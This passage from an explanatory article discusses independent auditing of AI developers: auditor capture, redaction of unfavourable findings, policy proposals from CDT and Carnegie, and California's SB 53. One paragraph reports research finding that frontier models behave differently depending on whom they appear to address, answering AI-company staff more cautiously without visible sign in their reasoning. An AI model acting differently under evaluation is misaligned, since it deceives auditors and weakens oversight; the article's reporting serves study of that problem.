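Chiodo and Lilian Edwards, a law professor who also directs a consultancy, worry that evaluators who work inside a company will make friends with the staff and become reluctant to criticise them. This partly conflicts with Chiodo's first point, since an auditor can't interview people for months without getting to know them. Regularly changing the team members would reduce the problem, but the team would lose some of what they had learned about the company.

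Amodei said Anthropic could redact sensitive or proprietary information but couldn't remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards still expects political and commercial considerations to influence redactions. A finding that a company's safeguards are weak may be both unfavourable and useful to an attacker, so a rule based on the company's motives for redacting is hard to enforce unless someone else sees the full text.

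Models may also treat auditors differently from customers. In August 2026, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models changed their behaviour depending on who they appeared to be talking to, even when the task was the same. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to employees of AI companies. Older models' visible reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning doesn't, so an auditor can't easily tell when this has happened. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that researchers don't really know how to solve the problem.

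### What policy researchers propose

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that works on digital rights, supports outside assessment in principle but warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a bad system could overlook the most important causes of harm, or do more to protect AI companies than the public. The paper gives Local Law 144 as an example of a law whose scope was apparently too narrow to change what employers did.

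Its companion piece, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds that evaluators often struggle to build tests that measure what they intend, and that experts disagree about the main risks and how they would arise. The center therefore wants lawmakers to design the rules carefully before relying on assessment results. It distinguishes audits of particular uses, certification by IVOs, a single national testing body, government approval before release, and evaluators placed inside companies. These designs suit different problems. Annual audits can compare a hiring tool's selection rates using a year of data, but at a frontier developer they could come months after a dangerous model was released.

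*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favourable to starting with disclosure. It defends the approach behind SB 53, in which companies design their own safety practices and publish evidence about them while public bodies check the claims. It argues that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could lock in bad policy, and that the disclosures would give legislators better evidence for the next law. The report recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

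One contributor has since joined Anthropic, an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI, and another contributor now works at the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53. All three did the work before moving, and their knowledge of the companies and the state may have improved it, but they now work for organisations the law affects.

So far, SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. It punishes false statements and protects whistleblowers, but a regulator who doubts a published risk assessment has no audit report to compare it with. California could fill that gap by requiring developers to hire one of the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that SB 813 will create. Also requiring that the state receive the unredacted report would avoid the main weakness of the Illinois law.
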